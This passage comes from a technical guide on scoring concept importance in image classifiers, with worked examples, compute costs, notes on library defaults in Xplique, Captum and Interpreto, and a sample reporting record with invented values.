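Elangovan and Ting extend the problem to comparisons between networks. They argue that anyone who claims a network has stable explanations must name the explanation method. They trained three image classifiers to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first training only the final part of each network and then the whole network. They compared the heatmaps from before and after the second stage on 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages.

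The two heatmap methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both weight a late layer's activations by gradients. The table shows the average overlap between the earlier and later heatmaps, where 1 means that they highlight exactly the same area:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting call it.

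Even that change depends heavily on the class weights. Tuberculosis makes up 4 per cent of the test images but 53 per cent of the weight in the average, and it accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM. In the paper's paired comparison of images, the lead is only 0.019. Within individual classes, the order of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 changes only for pneumonia.

The experiment also covers only two related methods, three networks and one medical task. Low overlap may not be a fault in an explanation, because training the whole network may have changed what it relies on. Still, Grad-CAM++ lowered InceptionV3's overlap much more than DenseNet201's, so anyone making a claim about concepts, such as "this network relies less on backgrounds", should name the score behind it.

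Elangovan and Ting want papers that make such claims to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. The choice of methods matters more than their number. At the penultimate layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores, so reporting both would not be a cross-check.

### Why agreement does not prove a score right

Methods can agree because they fail in the same way. For the two interchangeable peel concepts, the plain gradient, gradient times input and occlusion all score both concepts as unimportant, although the logit depends only on these two.

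Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general version. Under their conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has that behaviour and gets that score from every complete and linear method. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper as evidence that disagreement is unavoidable, but this part of the proof shows that these methods can all agree on a score that gives no information about the model's behaviour near the input.

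Two scores can also agree because their methods have something in common. Many scores multiply by the concept's coefficient, so they tend to rank strongly present concepts first, whatever the head does. The analyst can measure this effect by recomputing both scores on heads with random weights. If the scores correlate at 0.80 on the real head and at 0.75 on random ones, most of their agreement probably comes from the coefficients. Scores computed from the same reconstruction also share its errors.

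Developers can train a network so that different explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training that lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. The resulting network may be easier to explain, but because it was trained for agreement, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

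## Choosing a score for a given task

An analyst who knows what an explanation is for can rule out most scores before computing any of them. It helps to ask six questions in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Does the answer need a sign? If readers have to know whether a concept counts for or against the output, leave out total Sobol indices, HSIC and VarGrad.
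2. Is it about one input or a whole class? For one input, leave out TCAV, which counts images. For a class, score each image separately and then choose a summary.
3. Is the head linear? If so, and the output is a logit or the difference between two logits, use gradient times input and stop here. For an unsigned answer, take its absolute value.
4. Could some concepts replace each other, or have an effect only together? If so, use Shapley values for a signed answer and total Sobol indices for an unsigned one. Otherwise, use occlusion.
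5. Are gradients available? Occlusion, Shapley values and Sobol indices don't need them. At a linear head without gradients, occlusion gives the same numbers as gradient times input.
6. How many head evaluations are affordable? If there are too few for occlusion, use Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. Without gradients, remove concepts in groups.

The third step rests on a proof. The preference for occlusion in the fourth step has not been proved, but occlusion scores come from an actual intervention and take little computing for a small dictionary. The one broad comparison of scores at earlier layers covers a single network, which is too little to settle the choice.

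### Checking for linearity and interactions

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) considers occlusion, gradient times input and insertion, which adds one concept to the baseline. The three rules agree when the class scores are affine (linear plus a constant), but they may differ after softmax, which makes the head nonlinear. The paper also defines an additivity error, the typical gap between the reconstructed model's output and the output that the importance scores add up to.

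A large additivity error for gradient times input rules out a linear head, but a small error doesn't show that the head is linear. The maximum head from the worked examples, y = max(u₁, u₂), isn't linear, yet its gradient times input scores always add up to the output.

Random masks give a stricter test. If the head is linear and the baseline is zero, the scores predict the output for any set of masks:

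g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ) = g(uVᵀ) − Σ(1 − mᵢ)φᵢ(u)

The analyst draws about 20 sets of masks and compares the predictions with the actual outputs. Suppose yellow colour is 1 and dimpled surface is 0.9, and a mask lowers yellow colour to 0.2. Gradient times input then predicts an output of 0.2, but the maximum head returns 0.9.

An analyst can check for interactions between concepts with one extra evaluation, by setting all the coefficients to zero at once and comparing the drop in output with the sum of the occlusion scores. A drop larger than the sum suggests that some concepts can replace each other, as with the two lemon peel concepts (a drop of 10 against a sum of 0). A smaller drop suggests that some concepts need each other, as with the two zebra concepts (8 against 16).

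The two errors can cancel. A head that added both pairs together would have a sum of 16 and a drop of 18, and this small gap looks harmless even though all four scores are misleading. Adding each concept alone to the zero baseline exposes the problem, because the resulting scores err in the opposite direction. This takes 25 more evaluations for a dictionary of 25 concepts.

### What each score costs

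For 25 concepts and one image, the scores need the following passes through the head:

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 points | about 30 | about 30 |
| Occlusion | 26 | 0 |
| Occlusion, including every pair | 326 | 0 |
| Total Sobol, 32 designs | 832 | 0 |
| Shapley values, 32 random orders | 832 | 0 |

The encoder runs once per image, whichever score is used. At the penultimate layer, the head is one small matrix multiplication, so even 832 evaluations take almost no time. If the head is half of a deep network, those evaluations take about as long as 416 runs of the whole model.

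A backward pass that stops at the coefficients takes roughly as long as a forward pass, so Integrated Gradients needs about 60 passes here, more than twice as many as occlusion. Above about 60 concepts, occlusion needs more. For dictionaries with thousands of active concepts, it makes sense to screen with gradients first.

The differences in computation matter more when explaining a whole class than a single image. For 500 images, gradient times input takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, occlusion takes 13,000 evaluations, and Sobol indices take 416,000.

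### Explaining one misclassified image

Suppose a network labels a photograph of an orange "lemon". The analyst wants to know why it chose lemon over orange, so the output to explain is the "lemon" logit minus the "orange" logit. At the penultimate layer, gradient times input is the first choice. In this invented example, it gives:

| Concept | Contribution to "lemon" | Contribution to "orange" | Difference |
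|---|---|---|---|
| Peel texture | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Green leaf | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Orange colour | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Peel texture contributes most to the "lemon" logit, but the leaf does more to put "lemon" ahead of "orange". An analyst can check this by removing the top concept and seeing whether the label changes. Without the leaf, the logits for "lemon" and "orange" are 6.5 and 7, so the label changes to "orange". Without peel texture, they are 3 and 2, so the image is still mislabeled "lemon". The analyst should look at the logits of all the classes after each removal, because a third class may overtake both.

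*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains pairs of confused classes using the same difference between logits. It uses Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline rather than Sobol indices because Integrated Gradients scores have a sign. At the penultimate layer, Integrated Gradients would give the same numbers as the last column of the table.

The main risk is that a dictionary made only from "lemon" images leaves the real cause of the mistake in the residual. Extracting the concepts from images of both classes makes this less likely.

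Explaining a single prediction requires a local score, because a ranking for the whole class can miss the concept behind that prediction. Peel texture was the most prevalent concept for "lemon", but Fel and colleagues found a cathedral roof that the network had labelled "lemon" because of its wedge shape.

A proof supports the choice of score at the penultimate layer. The theorems concern a single logit, but they also apply to the difference between two logits, because it is linear too. The case for explaining the difference instead of one logit depends on an argument about what the reader wants to know. The case for using occlusion at an earlier layer is also an argument, not a proof. For a single image, there is usually enough compute to remove every pair of concepts too.

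### Ranking concepts for a class

At the penultimate layer, the analyst should rank concepts by their mean contribution. At earlier layers, they should use the mean occlusion score, or the mean Shapley value if many images fail the interaction test.

The proof about C-Deletion supports the recommendation for the penultimate layer. The recommendation for earlier layers relies on an argument, because the experiment that favoured Sobol indices compared them only with TCAV.

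To check the ranking, the analyst can run C-Deletion on images that didn't contribute to it and compare the result with 100 random orders.

The main risk is that the mean score hides different kinds of image within the class. *Contrastive Concept Importance* defines both a mean signed score and a mean absolute score for a group of images, and reporting both shows where positive and negative effects cancel. It also helps to look at the images in which each concept ranks first.

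Two concepts with similar mean scores may be ranked in the wrong order by chance. Suppose their means differ by 0.3 and the difference between their scores varies across images with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 images, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.2, so the order is uncertain. With 400 images, it is 0.1, and the order is fairly secure.

Repeating the calculation on the same images doesn't test whether the ranking depends on which images were sampled. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a set of checks for concept explanations, measures consistency by the variance of each score over repeated runs. That is useful for Sobol indices, but an occlusion score with a fixed baseline is the same in every run, even if other images would change the ranking.

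### Finding out whether a model relies on a background

A network may recognise huskies partly by the snow behind them. The first choice for measuring this is occlusion with the label as the output. The analyst removes the snow concept, along with any near-duplicates, from every husky photograph in which it is active, and counts how many labels change. Zero is a better baseline than the mean over husky photographs, which would leave an average amount of snow in each one.

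The count of changed labels should be compared with the count for other concepts of similar size. A concept's size is the length of uᵢvᵢ, the part of the activation that is removed. Suppose removing snow changes 35 of 100 labels. If removing the other concepts also changes about 35, the network may simply be reacting to altered activations, but if it changes only 4, snow in particular matters to the network.

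The opposite experiment requires one evaluation per image. The analyst selects photographs of wolves without snow, sets the snow coefficient to its median value in snowy photographs, and counts how many labels change to "husky".

A test on real photographs can check whether the network relies on snow. If it does, it should make more mistakes on huskies without snow and on wolves in snow. This test doesn't depend on the dictionary or produce artificial activations, but the photographs may differ in ways other than snow.

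The main risk is that the analyst sees a low score for snow and wrongly concludes that the model doesn't rely on it. The score could be low because the model uses another concept, such as pale winter light, when snow is missing. The factorisation may also have merged snow with white fur, or failed to find snow. If no concept in the dictionary clearly matches snow, the analyst can train a direction from pictures of snow and compute a TCAV score.

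Two experiments support these methods. Marks and colleagues removed gender concepts, and Kim and colleagues tested TCAV with planted captions. Neither experiment compared occlusion with other scores, so the preference for occlusion here is still based on argument rather than experiment.

### Examining a model that accepts only queries

When the analyst can send activations to the head and read the output but can't compute gradients, occlusion is again the first choice. It takes 26 queries for 25 concepts. Estimating the gradient by changing each coefficient slightly would also take 26 queries and would still miss saturated concepts.

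The analyst can check the occlusion scores with the random-mask linearity test, which brings the total to about 46 queries. If the predictions are good, the scores describe the head well over the range of the masks. If the predictions are poor, the analyst can instead compute Shapley values from 32 random orders, which takes 832 queries. Shapley values keep the sign and the units, which Sobol indices would lose for the same number of queries.

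The main risk is the form of the output. If the service returns softmax probabilities, the analyst should take the logarithm of the ratio between two of them:

log(p₁ ÷ p₂) = logit₁ − logit₂

The log of the ratio of two class probabilities recovers the difference between their logits exactly, along with any linearity in that difference. But a service that rounds to three decimal places will return 0 for a class 10 logits behind, which makes the ratio useless. If the service returns only a label, the analyst can count label changes but can't measure smaller effects.

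The proof that supports gradient times input also supports this recommendation when the head is linear. For any other head, the recommendation is supported by an argument rather than a proof, and the mask test is the main evidence that the scores are usable for that model.

### What current libraries compute

Three open-source libraries offer concept scores, but their defaults differ. Xplique, a general explanation toolbox, includes CRAFT. The presentation *Xplique* (2024), by the DEEL project that develops the toolbox, also lists tools to extract and test concept directions. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, provides TCAV in its *Concept-based Interpretability* module. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) introduced *Interpreto*, a library for explaining language models, and its *Base Classes* page documents its concept scores.

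| | Xplique, CRAFT class | Captum, TCAV class | Interpreto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | Total Sobol index | Share of positive derivatives, and a magnitude score | Coefficient × gradient |
| Baseline | Zero, because masks multiply the coefficients | None | Zero, implicitly |
| Default sampling | 32 designs, 20 concepts | One direction per concept and comparison set | One gradient per output |
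| Combining inputs | One score per concept over all the fitted images | Over all the inputs supplied | None: separate scores for each text |

Xplique's CRAFT class, by Fel and colleagues, requires non-negative activations. It scores the whole set of fitted images unless the user supplies a particular one. The documentation doesn't give the rule for combining images, so anyone publishing a class ranking should check the code.

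The documentation strongly recommends taking activations from before global average pooling, which averages each activation over the positions in the image. In a ResNet, only the averaging and one linear layer follow, so the logit is still linear in the activations. The default Sobol estimate then uses hundreds of evaluations for each image, although the analyst could compute the contributions exactly from the weights.

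Captum has no automatic concept extraction, so users supply the example images. Its magnitude score is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the sum of the absolute values of all derivatives. With derivatives of 3, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the share of derivatives that are positive is 0.25, and the magnitude score is 0.67. Neither score has units, so neither measures how much the concept changes the logit.

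Captum's TCAV class uses LayerGradientXActivation by default but switches off the multiplication by the activation, leaving the plain gradient. Users who pass in the same method themselves get the multiplication unless they also switch it off. The multiplication can reverse the sign that TCAV counts for an example. With a gradient of (2, −1), an activation of (1, 3) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 0.4, but the multiplied version gives −1.2.

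By default, the Interpreto library rescales the scores so that their absolute values add up to 1. The lemon photograph's contributions of 3, −2.5, 1 and 0 would become 0.46, −0.38, 0.15 and 0. As with Sobol indices, this loses the units and distorts averages over texts, so turning the rescaling off is better when ranking concepts for a class.

Interpreto explains the logits for classifiers, but for generated text it explains the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which can saturate. *ConceptM3oE* (2026), a paper on a pathology model, also scores concepts by gradient times input. When the target is another concept, it differentiates the score before the final sigmoid, because the gradient of the probability is unstable for confident predictions.

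Interpreto also has occlusion and Sobol scores, but only for input words. Poché and colleagues plan to connect these scores to concepts and recommend checking explanations with further tests such as ablation. None of the concept classes in the table provides an occlusion score. Writing one takes a few lines of code, with a function that turns coefficients into activations and runs the head, and a loop that sets one coefficient to zero at a time.

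The class index is worth checking in any library. The standalone CRAFT package (*craft xai* on PyPI) takes the index of the logit to explain as an argument, and a wrong index could produce a believable ranking for the wrong class. Poché and colleagues describe a similar problem in an example scenario, where a model appears to confuse fear with sadness because two data sources number the emotions differently.

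### A record to publish with the ranking

The record below is for a class ranking at an earlier layer, where the settings matter most. It follows Sarpong and Commey's checklist, adapted to concepts, and all its values are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which concepts raise the "lemon" logit most, in images that the network labels "lemon"? |
| Model and output | ResNet50, third of four blocks; "lemon" logit before softmax |
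| Dictionary | NMF, 25 concepts from 1,000 images; directions of unit length |
| Images scored | 400 others that the network labels "lemon" |
| Reconstruction | Same top label for 93% of images; average logit error 0.4 |
| Score | Signed occlusion, one concept at a time, from the reconstruction |
| Baseline | Zero |
| Summary over images | Mean; mean absolute value in an appendix |
| Cost | 10,800 head evaluations, including one per image with every concept removed |
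| Main results, with standard errors | Peel texture 3.1 ± 0.2; leaves 0.8 ± 0.1; cut wedge 0.7 ± 0.1; wooden table −0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Uncertain order | Leaves and cut wedge: difference 0.1 ± 0.12 |
| Interactions | Scores add up to 6.2; removing every concept lowers the logit by 7.0 |
| C-Deletion, zero baseline | 4.1 on 200 new images; lowest of 100 random orders 5.0 |
| C-Deletion, mean baseline | 5.2 on the same images; lowest of 100 random orders 5.6 |
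| Random heads | Average rank correlation with the real head's ranking 0.2, over 100 heads |
| Software | Own code for occlusion; random seeds and class index published with it |
| Known weaknesses | Two yellow concepts have similar directions and may replace each other; some activations after removal are far from real ones |
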